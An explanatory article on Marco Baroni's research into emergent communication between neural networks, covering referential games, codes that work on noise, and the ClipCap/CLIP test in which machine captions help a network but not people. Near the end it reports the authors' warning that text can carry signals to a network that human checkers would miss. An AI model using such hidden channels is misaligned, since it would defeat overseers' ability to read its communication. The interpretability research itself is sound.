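# Marco Baroni's research on emergent communication and whether people can understand it

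## What do neural networks talk about when they invent their own signals?

Marco Baroni is a computational linguist at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona who studies how artificial neural networks communicate. He earned a doctorate in linguistics from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2000, joined Facebook's AI research team in 2016 and moved to Pompeu Fabra in 2019, according to *Baroni, Marco*, his profile at the Catalan research institution ICREA.

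Much of Baroni's work is on emergent communication, in which neural networks develop meanings for their messages as they learn a shared task, without being taught those meanings. In their survey of the field, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) stress that the symbols have no meaning or rules of use when a simulation begins. The task is often a referential game, in which a sender sees a target image and sends a message, and a receiver must pick the target out of several images. In *Emergent Language*, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) trace the game to the philosopher David Lewis, who used a simple signalling game to study how conventions arise.

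A round might use two photographs, one of a car and one of a dog. The car is the target, and the dog is the distractor, or wrong image. The sender, a neural network, receives both photographs with the car marked and sends one symbol from a fixed list, such as number 37. The receiver, a second network, gets that symbol and the same two photographs, unmarked and in random order, and points to one. Both networks get a reward of 1 if the receiver points to the car and 0 if it points to the dog.

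At the start, 37 is an arbitrary number, and the receiver does no better than chance, which is 50% with two images. As the rounds go by, a learning rule adjusts both networks to make rewarded choices more likely. The reward is the only training signal, so nothing in the training tells the sender to use 37 for cars or checks whether it does. A pair of networks with a high score therefore has a working protocol (a shared mapping from images to messages), but we can't tell from the score what the symbols refer to in the images.

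### Symbols that looked like words

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) made one of the first attempts to play this game with real photographs, in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*. Later papers date the game to 2017, when they presented it at a conference. They took 100 photographs of each of 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, and paired photographs of different concepts. VGG, a network already trained to name objects in photographs, turned each picture into a long list of numbers. The agents, as the field calls networks that act in a task, received these lists instead of the photographs.

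With 10 or 100 symbols available, every pair of agents reached a success rate of 99% or 100%. To find out what the symbols meant, Lazaridou and her co-authors grouped the concepts by the symbol that the sender used most often for each. They then sorted the concepts into 20 broad categories, such as mammal and weapon, and measured purity, the share of concepts that belong to the majority category of their group. In the best case, the sender used 58 symbols and reached a purity of 46%, compared with about 19% for randomly shuffled symbols. A simpler kind of sender used only two symbols, which seemed to correspond roughly to living and non-living things. This distinction is also very basic in human thinking, which gave reason to suspect that the networks had found concepts.

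The team also tried a harder version in which the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, with "dog" as the common target, so that the agents could not rely on the details of one photograph. Success stayed high and purity rose a little, from 41% to 45% in one like-for-like comparison. The purity expected by chance rose more, however, so the margin over chance in that comparison fell from 23 points to 21. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the symbols seemed to capture general conceptual properties of the objects rather than low-level visual ones.

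The two-symbol result is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Suppose one symbol meant "living" and the other "non-living". When the pair was a cow and a cat, the same symbol would fit both, and the receiver would have to guess. Even if the concepts were split evenly between the two categories, half of all pairs would contain two concepts from the same category, so success could not exceed 75%, yet the agents scored 99%.

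In an earlier pilot study, *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016) found agents using another method. They restricted the agents to two symbols, examined the sender's weights and found that it was in a sense "cheating". It might, for example, send symbol 1 if the third number in the target's list is larger than the third number in the distractor's, and otherwise send symbol 2. A receiver that has learned the same rule picks the picture with the larger number when it receives symbol 1. This works for nearly any two pictures, although the symbol describes neither. The rule would also explain the living/non-living split if that number happened to be generally higher for animals.

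### Comparing what two networks see

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt both versions of the 2017 game and examined the agents' internal representations instead of their symbols. Each agent first converts an incoming picture into its own list of numbers. Two networks can use their numbers in different ways, so Bouchacourt and Baroni compared the patterns of similarity between pictures rather than the lists themselves. For every possible pair among 4,610 test pictures, they computed how alike the two pictures were inside the sender, inside the receiver, and in the VGG lists that both agents took as input. They then correlated the results. A correlation of 1 means that two systems rank all the pairs in the same order, from most to least alike, and a correlation near 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The method comes from neuroscience, where it is called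 representational similarity analysis.

They expected the agents' representations to become more similar to each other and to the input. VGG's upper layers already put similar objects near each other, and the agents only have to choose between different kinds of object, so keeping VGG's arrangement would be an easy solution. Only the first half of the prediction held. In the 96 runs out of 100 where the agents learned to communicate, sender and receiver correlated at 0.98 with each other, but each correlated at only 0.33 with the input. In the four runs that failed, the agents stayed closer to the input (0.58 for the sender, 0.42 for the receiver) and correlated much less with each other (0.39). Four runs are not many, but they fit the idea that the agents had to move away from the input to agree with each other.

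The drift is easier to see in individual pairs of pictures. Two photographs of avocados, which look much alike to a person, had a similarity of 0.82 in the input, on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.27 inside the sender and −0.59 inside the receiver. A cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input, but 0.94 inside the sender and 0.95 inside the receiver. For both pairs, the two agents' representations were consistent with each other but not with how a person would see the pictures.

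Bouchacourt and Baroni found that pictures of the same concept moved apart inside the agents. Average similarity within a concept fell from 1.94 in the input to 0.57 in the sender, on a standardised scale. This is evidence against an innocent explanation for some of the drift, which is that agents that never have to tell one dog from another might stop registering differences between dogs, much as people become less sensitive to differences within a category. In that case, the pictures should have moved closer together.

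Showing the two agents different photographs helped only somewhat, and 19 of 100 runs succeeded. In those runs, the agents' representations correlated at 0.90 with each other and at 0.40 and 0.37 with the input. Representations of pictures of the same concept still became less similar, though to a lesser degree.

### Playing the game with random noise

To test whether trained agents were ignoring the objects in the pictures, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the pictures with random numbers, without training the agents further. If the agents were ignoring the objects, their accuracy should hardly change. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

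| Agents trained on | Tested on the same pictures for both | Tested on different pictures | Tested on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pictures for both | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

When the agents were given noise, their score fell by only five points in the first case. In the second, they did slightly better on noise than on new pictures from the game they were trained on. A code made of words for dogs and chairs should fail on noise, which contains neither.

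Bouchacourt and Baroni also showed the sender 1,000 pairs of noise inputs, each pair twice, switching which input was the target. In more than 99% of pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed. They took this as a sign that the symbol expresses a relation between the two inputs, because a symbol that means something like "the one with the larger value" has to change when the target does.

That check is weak evidence on its own, because a sender that gave every input its own fixed label would also change symbols on a swap, so long as the two labels differed. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that agents do something similar, turning low-level visual content into hash codes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. The results across vocabulary sizes are probably better evidence for comparison. Bouchacourt and Baroni report the same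 patterns with anything from two symbols to 1,000, and with only two symbols, fixed labels again cannot exceed the 75% ceiling. They also used the 2017 sender whose design favours combining the two pictures number by number, which makes a comparison easy to learn. Whether the symbols express comparisons or act as hash codes, they do not name things.

The term "low-level" can mislead here. Lazaridou and Baroni give the example of comparing average pixel intensity in patches of the two images, but the agents of 2017 and 2018 never received pixels. Whatever they compared was in the numbers VGG computed from the images. Those numbers carry information about objects, so comparisons between them will tend to match object categories to some degree, and this may be all that the purity scores picked up. Success on noise shows that the agents could manage without objects, but they may still have used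 objects when there were some. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) are accordingly careful in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, writing that the code "(also)" denoted low-level features.

Later work makes the result look less like an accident of one experiment. In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) call a protocol semantically consistent if two inputs that share a message are, on average, closer to each other than two inputs picked at random. They prove that, when the receiver can learn any mapping, a protocol can solve the referential game perfectly without being semantically consistent. Even randomly assigned messages can be optimal, because distractors are chosen at random and success depends only on how rarely the target and a distractor share a message, not on which images share one. If the receiver instead has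 to reconstruct the target from the message, with a penalty for distance from the original, every optimal protocol is semantically consistent. The sender in their proof sees only the target, so the problem does not depend on the sender comparing the target with a distractor.

Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, repeated the similarity analysis with a newer pretrained network, DINOv2, in place of VGG. The agents' representations again grew more alike and drifted from the input, and the agents could still communicate about noise. When the team added a penalty for drift during training, the representations stayed close to the input but the agents still beat chance on noise, so drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation for their success.

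### Why people should be able to follow

An opaque code is good enough for networks to communicate with each other, but Baroni and his co-authors want networks to communicate with people too. Lazaridou and Baroni argue that networks able to solve problems by communicating "with each other and with us" should be more flexible and more useful in everyday life. They also warn that agents trained only with each other may simply be adapting to one partner, and so may have trouble communicating with a human who takes that partner's place.

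Dessì and colleagues also worry about oversight. If people cannot comprehend how self-driving cars inform each other about dangerous objects, they write, "practical and ethical problems might arise". They add that a code of separate symbols, like the words of a language, is easier to decode and can help people understand why the agents made their decisions. Baroni, Dessì and Lazaridou (2022), in *Emergent Language-Based Coordination In Deep Multi-Agent Systems*, list opaque protocols among the field's ethical issues, under transparency.

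These reasons call for two different properties. Messages are interpretable if an analyst can work out their meaning by studying many examples. An investigator who wants to know why a car braked, for instance, can collect thousands of its messages and look for what the occasions have in common. A person who has to act on one message as it arrives needs it to be intelligible, which in a referential game means that the person can use it to pick the right image. Purity scores bear on interpretability, but testing intelligibility requires a human to play the receiver.

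In 2016, Lazaridou and colleagues had the sender alternate between playing the game and learning the ordinary names of 100 kinds of object, so that each symbol had an English word attached. They then showed people two images and the sender's word, and asked which image the word suited better. People chose correctly 68% of the time, on pairs that the trained receiver had always got right. Some correct choices took imagination, as when all ten people shown the word "dolphin" picked an image of open sea.

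That sender had been trained on English, but Dessì and colleagues also studied networks that invented their own symbols while learning to see from scratch. They claim that these symbols are partly interpretable, and leave open whether they are interpretable enough for work with people. Writing in English does not guarantee that a message will help people. In a 2022 experiment by Baroni and co-authors, machine-written captions that helped a network find an image barely helped people.

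## Can networks invent symbols that people can interpret?

The agents in the 2016 and 2018 studies processed images with VGG, a vision network trained on pictures that people had labelled. Any similarity between the agents' symbols and human categories could therefore have come from those labels. In 2021, Dessì and colleagues trained agents without labels. The sender and receiver each started with an untrained vision network, of a common design called ResNet-50, which learned only through the referential game.

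The game was also much harder. The sender saw only the target, not the distractors, and sent one of 2,048 symbols. The receiver had to find the target among 128 images, where a random guess would be right 0.8% of the time. The agents trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection that people have sorted into categories such as "hamster". The photographs came from 1,000 categories, but the agents never received the category names. The team provided more than twice as many symbols as categories so that the agents could not infer the right number of groups from the size of the vocabulary.

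With 1.3 million training pictures and 2,048 symbols, each symbol covers about 635 pictures on average, so the sender has to put pictures into groups. The proof by Ben Zion and colleagues implies that these groups need not make sense to a person. If the sender uses its symbols equally often, the probability that at least one of the 127 distractors shares the target's symbol is only about 6%, however arbitrary the groups are.

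### Learning to choose a symbol

To train a neural network, a program usually calculates how a tiny change to each weight (an adjustable number inside the network) would change the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This procedure fails when the sender has to choose a single symbol, because a tiny change to its weights nearly always leaves the choice the same and occasionally switches it, say from symbol 37 to symbol 512, so there is no gradual effect to measure.

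Dessì and colleagues got round this with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the choice with a blend of symbols during training. The sender gives each symbol a score v, adds a random number s to each score, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1:

share of symbol i = exp((vᵢ + sᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((vⱼ + sⱼ)/τ)

The random numbers sometimes lift another symbol above the sender's top-scoring one, so the sender tries alternatives. The temperature, τ, controls how even the blend is. Without the random numbers, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and 40%, 33% and 27% at a temperature of 5, the value the team used. The shares change smoothly as the sender's weights change, so the training program can trace the receiver's error back through the message and correct both networks. After training, the sender sends its top-scoring symbol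 instead of a blend.

### Stopping the agents from matching pixels

The game is very similar to contrastive self-supervised learning, which teaches networks to see without labels. SimCLR, a well-known version that Chen and colleagues published in 2020, makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping it, changing its colours and blurring it. A network turns each copy into a list of numbers. It learns to make the lists similar for copies of the same picture and dissimilar for copies of different pictures, which amounts to finding a target among distractors. The main differences are that SimCLR uses the same network on both sides and passes long lists of numbers between them instead of one symbol.

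SimCLR needs the altered copies, because a network would trivially turn two identical pictures into identical lists. The communication game doesn't need them, but Dessì and colleagues suspected that they would help. If the sender gets the head of a dog in a yellowish tint and the receiver gets the whole dog, slightly blurred, the agents can't succeed by matching pixel values. So the team gave sender and receiver different altered views of every training picture, and trained other agents on identical pictures for comparison. The main tests used unaltered pictures. The results for agents with separate vision networks were as follows.

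| Pictures in training | New pictures, familiar categories | Unseen categories | Random noise | Altered views in the test as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical for both agents | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% | 1.9% |
| Altered views | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% | 65.6% |

Judged only on new pictures, agents trained with altered views did worse than agents trained on identical pictures. But the agents trained on identical pictures could also find one patch of random noise among 128 in 43.4% of rounds. This rose to 84.7% when the two agents shared a single vision network, a setup closer to the earlier experiments. Agents trained with altered views did no better than chance on noise.

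The last column is arguably stronger evidence because it involves real photographs. When the two agents got different crops of the same picture, the code learned from identical pictures barely worked. Two robots will almost never have exactly the same view of an object, so the code with the higher score in the first column would be of little use to them.

The team chose 80 unseen categories, such as eucalyptus, yellowtail and drawer, that were neither in the training set nor broader or narrower terms for anything in it. Agents that had trained on identical pictures lost less than half a point on these, as expected if their code had little to do with what the pictures depict. Agents that had trained on altered views lost almost ten points but still reached 72.0%. The new categories came from familiar areas such as plants, fish and furniture, so the test is whether a symbol used for other fish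 can also apply to a yellowtail. The team did not expect single symbols to work for wholly new kinds of thing.

To find out how much the sender's vision network had learned about objects from the game, Dessì and colleagues froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output, this time with the ImageNet labels. The classifier chose the right category out of 1,000 for 59.0% of pictures when the agents had separate vision networks and for 60.2% when they shared one. SimCLR, a method designed specifically to train vision networks, reached 60.6%, and a network trained on labels from the start reached 76.5%. Agents that had trained on identical pictures became good at the game but learned almost nothing about objects, and their result was below 5%.

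Altered views may not be the only way to make agents score at chance on noise. Dessì and colleagues also retrained the 2017 sender, which receives the target together with the distractors, using a pretrained ResNet-50 and 127 distractors. Agents with this sender found the target in only 31.2% of rounds, but they stayed at chance on noise without any altered views. Bouchacourt and Baroni had found that the same kind of sender succeeded on noise when there were only two pictures. Dessì and colleagues leave the difference to future work, so it isn't fully clear what makes agents develop a code that works on noise.

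### What the symbols pick out

Failure on noise means that the agents need something that photographs have and noise lacks. Whether people would recognise that something is a separate question. Dessì and colleagues first approached it by comparing the sender's symbols with the ImageNet labels, using normalized mutual information:

nMI = I(S; L) / ((H(S) + H(L)) / 2)

Here H(S) and H(L) are the entropies of the symbols and the labels, which measure how unpredictable each is. I(S; L) is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing the symbol reduces uncertainty about the label. The result is 0 if the symbol carries no information about the label and 1 if symbols and labels match one to one.

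Agents with separate vision networks and altered views scored 0.58. For comparison, the team used a standard algorithm to sort the features that SimCLR computes from the pictures into 2,048 clusters, which scored 0.59. This is a demanding comparison because the algorithm is designed to produce coherent groups, while the agents formed theirs as a side effect of playing the game.

Agents that had trained on identical pictures, and that still succeeded on noise, scored 0.50, which is close to chance with so many symbols. The test set has about 50,000 pictures, so each of the roughly 2,000 symbols covers about 24 of them. Even if the sender picked symbols at random, a given symbol would occur with at most 24 or so of the 1,000 categories, and knowing the symbol would appear to rule out all the others. If the symbols occur equally often, random ones score about 0.5. The agents' 0.50 was significantly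 above chance in the team's own test, but it cannot be far above it. By the same reasoning, 0.58 and SimCLR's 0.59 are real but modest improvements on chance.

The two protocols differ more clearly when every pair of pictures that share a symbol is scored by how close their categories are in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of kinds. Using one symbol for cats and dogs is then penalized less than using one for cats and skyscrapers. The score was 0.18 with altered views, the same as for the SimCLR clusters, and 0.08 with identical pictures.

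Both measures depend on ImageNet's own categories, so a symbol for some other sensible category scores low. The agents seem to have used many such categories. The team displayed randomly chosen pictures for each of the nine symbols that the sender used most. One symbol went with birds on branches and another with dogs indoors. These are easy to recognise, but no single English word covers either. Other groups were looser, such as objects that glow in the dark, or manufactured things with simple flat shapes. Some groups overlapped, with one symbol that seemed to cover living things in grass and another only mammals in grass. Such categories also help explain how the agents handled kinds of object they had not seen before, since a bird of an unfamiliar species can still fit the category of birds on branches.

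These descriptions are the most persuasive evidence that the symbols mean something to people, but they cover only nine of the 2,042 symbols that the sender used on the test pictures. The most frequent symbol appeared 135 times, so those nine account for under 2.5% of the pictures. The researchers also wrote the descriptions themselves. People can often find something in common among a dozen pictures if they can describe it in any words they like, and nobody checked whether a second person would also come up with "dogs indoors".

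In their first abstract, which is still on the website of NeurIPS, the conference where they presented the work, Dessì and colleagues called the protocol "largely interpretable". They changed this to "partially interpretable" in the published paper, a description that fits the evidence better. They did not test the protocol with a person as the receiver.

### A shared code for networks that can already see

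If two companies have each built a robot and neither wants to alter its vision system, the two vision networks can't be trained together. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) looked for a protocol that such systems could share. The team, which included Dessì and Baroni, published a much expanded version in 2025 with seven pretrained vision networks. Most had learned from ImageNet labels, but one had learned from a different collection of pictures and another had learned without labels. The team froze all seven and added small trainable layers to send and receive messages.

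A message in this game is a list of 64 numbers between 0 and 1, which the receiver uses to pick out the target from 64 images. The program kept pairing senders and receivers at random during training, so each sender had to work with every receiver. Accuracy averaged 98.2% across all 49 pairings, compared with 1.6% by chance. Different senders also produced very similar messages for the same picture, so the networks had settled on a single code rather than seven separate ones.

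Newcomers learned the code quickly. When Mahaut and colleagues added a network to an established group and trained only the newcomer's communication layers, it reached at least 90% accuracy in every run. Four networks that the team had not used before exceeded 95% after one pass through the training pictures. Such quick learning would be useful for adding a new device to a fleet, and it suggests that networks with different designs and training represent objects in fairly similar ways.

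These agents scored at chance on noise even without altered views, and adding altered views made them perform worse. Mahaut and colleagues think this is probably because the pretrained networks already ignore low-level detail, so the alterations only make the task harder for the few layers that can still learn.

The networks were weakest at telling similar things apart. In most of these experiments, the distractors were random, so a target magpie might appear among buses and bananas. When all 32 candidates belonged to the same ImageNet class, accuracy fell to 36.5%. A code made only of class names would achieve 3.1%, so the messages must carry some finer detail. But at that accuracy, a self-driving car that had to point out one pedestrian among several would be wrong most of the time. Training with similar-looking distractors brought no improvement, and accuracy on this test dropped to 14.2%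 for the whole group.

### Finding meaning in lists of numbers

With 2,048 symbols, an analyst can collect all the pictures that share a symbol and look for what they have in common. That doesn't work when every picture gets its own list of 64 numbers. Mahaut and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns each message into a longer list of numbers, here 1,024, then tries to rebuild the message from that list. A penalty during training pushes most of these numbers towards zero, leaving only a few to describe each message. As a result, each number, or feature, tends to take on its own meaning. The team could then look at the pictures whose messages came closest to a given feature.

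For one feature, the nearest pictures showed black dogs on white backgrounds. The dogs belonged to several breeds and ImageNet classes, and one was a drawing, so the feature doesn't depend on a particular class or on photographic detail. It may not depend on dogs either. Among photographs of places, the nearest pictures had no dogs, but mostly showed dark objects, such as killer whales or people in black clothes, on white backgrounds, such as snow or a tablecloth. Someone who had defined the feature as "black dog" from the ImageNet pictures alone would have misread the messages about these photographs. Another feature grouped vehicles with large animals, perhaps because horses pull carriages, though the team says it may also just have more than one meaning.

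The team checked these readings only lightly. It prepared 30 sets of ten ImageNet pictures. Some sets belonged to features close to messages about celebrity faces, some to features close to messages about places, and the rest to features close to neither. One author, without knowing which sets were which, sorted them into faces, landscapes or city scenes, and neither, and scored well above chance. This supports a broad link between certain features and faces or places, but doesn't show how many of the 1,024 features a person could name. The reported features also come from a single pair of networks, which the team describes as representative.

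Mahaut and colleagues chose continuous messages, although Dessì and colleagues had argued in 2021 that separate symbols are easier for people to decode. In their tests with symbols, the group of networks reached only 62.4% accuracy with a vocabulary of 256 and 78.5% with 8,192. With sequences of up to ten symbols, the networks never did better than chance. Symbols were harder to train and did no better on unseen categories, so the team dropped them, but noted that researchers who care most about interpretability could look for better training methods. The 2021 agents had done well with symbols when they could adapt their whole vision networks, so the problem may lie in training only a few thin layers on top of frozen ones.

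Messages made of numbers are hard to convert into symbols after training. When the team rounded every number in a message to 0 or 1, accuracy fell almost to chance. Adding even a small amount of random noise to the messages lowered accuracy by 22 points. The meaning is in small differences spread over all 64 numbers, which a person could not pick out by eye.

Other researchers have tried to automate decoding messages made of symbols. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, trained a translation system on agents' six-symbol messages and on English image captions, without information about which caption went with which message. On an automatic measure of how well a text fits its picture, the best translations averaged 0.19, compared with 0.29 for real captions and 0.15 for translations of messages from untrained agents. Some of the best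 translations mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, wrote an algorithm that groups messages by a known property of the picture, such as the shape it contains, and looks for positions where the symbol never changes within a group. The algorithm needs a list of properties, and they warn that it may work less well when a whole message stands for one concept, which is always the case for single-symbol messages.

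## Why did English captions that helped a machine fail people?

English captions written by one network can help another network but barely help people, even though people already know what the words mean and should not need this kind of decoding. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, including Baroni, 2022) tested a captioner, a network that writes a sentence describing an image, with a retriever, which picks the image that best matches a sentence. With the captioner's sentences, the retriever found the right image nearly three times as often as it would have by guessing. People who read the same sentences did barely better than chance.

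The team used both networks ready-made, without changing them. The networks had never trained together, so they had no chance to develop a code through a shared game, as the agents of 2021 did.

### Ten frames from one scene

The images came from ImageCoDe, a dataset that Krojer, Adlakha and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Image Retrieval from Contextual Descriptions*. Each item has ten similar images and a description of one of them. Dessì and colleagues used the harder portion, in which all ten images are frames from the same video scene and neighbouring frames are often nearly identical.

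Crowd workers had written the descriptions. They saw all ten frames in order, with the target marked, and had to distinguish it from the other frames without mentioning them. One wrote, "No bridesmaid visible at all," which would be an odd caption for a single photograph but is a useful clue when bridesmaids appear in the other frames.

The retriever was CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two parts, called encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained the encoders on 400 million images and accompanying texts from the internet. The training was contrastive, like SimCLR's, but it matched each image with its own text instead of with another altered copy. To find an image from a caption, CLIP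 computes a score for each candidate:

score of image i = t · vᵢ

Here t is the caption's list and vᵢ is the image's list. The dot means that CLIP multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. CLIP picks the image with the highest score. It scores each image separately, so it never directly compares one image with another.

The captioner was ClipCap (Mokady, Hertz and Bermano, 2021), which also starts with CLIP's image encoder. A small mapping network converts the encoder's output into a form that the language model GPT-2 can process as if it were the beginning of a text, and GPT-2 continues with a caption, one word at a time. Dessì and colleagues used a version in which CLIP and GPT-2 were frozen and only the mapping network was trained, on photographs with human captions.

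ClipCap received only the target frame, so it had no information about what distinguished that frame from the other nine. Its captions were about half as long as the human ones and often wrong. It captioned one frame "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it" and another "A picture of a kitchen with a bunch of televisions on it."

On 1,872 items, an unmodified CLIP found the target 27.9% of the time with ClipCap's captions and 17.4% of the time with the human ones. Guessing would give 10%. The best earlier result with human captions was 22.3%, from a version of CLIP that Krojer and colleagues had trained on ImageCoDe and modified to take account of the other frames and their order.

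### The crossed test

To find out whether people could use ClipCap's captions too, the team recruited 36 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Between them, the participants saw 1,044 of the image sets, each once with the human caption and once with ClipCap's, and clicked on the frame that they thought matched the caption best. Each of the 2,088 questions went to one participant.

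| Who looked for the image | With human captions | With ClipCap's captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

CLIP scored exactly 50.0% on ClipCap's captions because of how the team chose the sets. They included all 522 in which CLIP found the target with ClipCap's caption, then added 522 chosen at random from those in which it failed. CLIP's 27.9% on the full set is a better measure of its performance, and puts the gap between CLIP and people at about 15 points rather than 37.

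This selection probably didn't lower people's score. It gave them an unusually large share of captions that had worked for CLIP, which would have raised their score if those captions had also worked for people. The paper doesn't give people's accuracy separately for CLIP's successes and failures, but the totals put an upper limit on their accuracy where CLIP succeeded. People scored 12.8% on 1,044 sets, which is about 134 correct answers. Even if all 134 were on sets that CLIP got right, people would have found 26% of the targets that CLIP found from the same captions.

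Guessing would have produced about 104 correct answers, with a standard error of just under 10. People got 134 right, which is roughly three standard errors above chance if the answers are independent, so ClipCap's captions probably helped them a little. The answers are not fully independent, because each participant gave about 29 of them and some sets appeared more than once with a different target.

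Suppose, for simplicity, that a caption either identifies the frame or leaves the reader to guess. ClipCap's captions would then have identified the frame for people about 3% of the time, compared with about 49% for human captions. For CLIP, ClipCap's captions would have identified it about 20% of the time on the full set.

### Why people scored only 54% with human captions

Krojer and colleagues had reported that people found the right image about 90% of the time. If the participants in the crossed test were careless, their low score with ClipCap's captions would mean little.

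Dessì and colleagues suggest that their score was lower partly because they used only video frames, which are harder than ImageCoDe's still photographs. But this can't explain much of the gap. People's overall accuracy was 90.9% on the part of ImageCoDe that the researchers used, and 1,872 of its 2,302 items are video frames. If every item counts equally, people must have scored at least 89% on the video frames, even if they got every still photograph right.

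The way Krojer and colleagues calculated their score probably matters more. They kept an item only if at least two out of three workers had found the target, then counted those same answers towards the accuracy. The score therefore could not fall below 67%, and new readers of the same descriptions would be likely to do worse. Krojer and colleagues also had a list of workers who had already proved accurate, which Dessì and colleagues mention as their other explanation.

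The display may also have made a difference. Krojer's workers saw each frame at nearly half the size of the screen and could flick between neighbouring frames with the arrow keys, which makes small changes much easier to spot. In the crossed test, people saw all ten frames together in two rows of five. The task took about 20 minutes, or roughly 19 seconds per question.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The team mixed in five easy questions to check attention, excluded anyone who got more than one of them wrong, and replaced participants who scored especially badly on human captions. Three of the researchers then took the test and scored 52%, 56% and 76%. Everyone in the final group scored well above chance on human captions, and the lowest score on those was about as high as the highest score on ClipCap's.

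### Simpler explanations for CLIP's success

A vague caption might only rule out frames from the other end of the scene. If the camera moves from a table to a window, "a table with food" excludes the last few frames, and a guess among the rest would be right more than 10% of the time. The team tested this by keeping only the frames immediately before and after the target as distractors. CLIP still chose correctly 48.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, so the captions also helped it tell neighbouring frames apart.

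ClipCap rarely gave all the neighbouring frames in a set the same caption, which would have made them impossible to tell apart. The team found 678 cases in which ImageCoDe uses nearby frames from one set as separate targets, and in 93.7% of these ClipCap had written at least two different captions. This shows only that the wording changed, perhaps just from "a man" to "a person". CLIP's 48.7% accuracy is better evidence that the changes carry information. If neighbouring frames had shared a caption, CLIP would have chosen the same frame whichever one was the target, and would have been right no more often than chance.

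CLIP did poorly with human captions because people wrote them in a style it handles badly. Words such as "visible", "not", "left" and "just" were typical of the human captions, while "woman", "table" and "food" were typical of ClipCap's. Krojer and colleagues had already found that CLIP's accuracy dropped sharply on descriptions that involved negation, hidden objects or tiny details. More than half of the descriptions they examined in the video portion also made sense only if the reader considered the other frames or what the writer was trying to convey.

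Practice with the style helps somewhat. Krojer's version of CLIP scored 14.9% on these items before any extra training and 17.3% after training on ImageCoDe's descriptions with random images as the wrong answers. It scored 21.1% when the wrong answers in training were frames from the same set, so most of the gain came from practice at telling similar frames apart. That was still below the 27.9% that CLIP without extra training scored with ClipCap's captions.

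Style can explain why CLIP did badly with human captions, but not why it did so well with ClipCap's. People's failure with ClipCap's captions is less surprising than it looks, because a caption written without seeing the distractors will usually fit all ten frames. If a person had described the target without seeing the other frames, human readers might have done little better than 12.8%.

The team did not collect plain human descriptions of the images, which would have been valuable. If CLIP did as well with those as with ClipCap's captions, we would not need to assume that the two networks had anything special in common. CLIP might just be better than people at picking which of ten similar frames best fits a vague sentence.

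### What the captioner and the retriever share

ClipCap and CLIP both rely on CLIP's image encoder, so a wrong caption could still point CLIP to the right frame. Suppose that none of ten frames of a kitchen contains a television, but a dark oven door makes the encoder's numbers for one frame slightly more like those for a television. ClipCap starts from these numbers and writes "televisions". CLIP then compares the caption with all ten frames and scores that frame highest because its numbers are the most television-like. A person sees no television in any of the frames and has to guess.

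ClipCap is known to inherit errors in this way. Mokady and colleagues describe a picture of a train with a bicycle next to it, for which ClipCap left out the bicycle because CLIP had not detected it. The earlier communication games also suggest that sharing a vision network makes private cues easier to use. When the 2021 agents trained on identical pictures, those that shared a vision network matched patches of random noise about twice as often as those with separate networks.

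The English caption would have to carry any such cue, because ClipCap doesn't pass its numbers to CLIP directly. CLIP's text encoder receives only a dozen or so words. But Radford and colleagues trained that encoder to match its output to the image encoder's, so both encoders could associate oven doors with the word "television".

The choice of frames may also have favoured CLIP. When Krojer and colleagues assembled each set, they added a frame only if its CLIP representation differed enough from those of the frames already chosen. CLIP therefore represents the frames in every set differently, even where a person would struggle to see a difference.

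The experiment doesn't show whether the captions contain a cue that only CLIP can use or one that other networks could use too. Dessì and colleagues got very similar results with other versions of ClipCap, but these also depend on CLIP. A retriever with an unrelated vision network would be a better test. Accuracy at chance would mean that only CLIP can use the cue, while accuracy as high as CLIP's would mean that the captions contain information that networks in general can use and people cannot.

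The authors "tentatively conclude" that networks trained on English may put information into sentences, and get it out again, in ways that English speakers do not. They acknowledge that they tested one dataset and one pair of networks, both dependent on CLIP, and that they don't know how the retriever gets the information out. They also point out that 27.9% is a low score, so CLIP only partly understands either kind of caption.

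They see possible uses for the effect, such as translating human captions into a form that retrievers handle better. They also warn that attackers could exploit behaviour that people can't follow. A sentence that looks harmless or clumsy to a person might convey something specific to a network, and someone checking the messages would miss it.

### Tests with newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the crossed test with newer models, so the finding still rests on one dataset and one pair of networks. Later work on ImageCoDe has had a different aim. *ContextBLIP* (2024), for example, adds a component that lets the retriever compare the candidate images with each other, to help it use complex descriptions.

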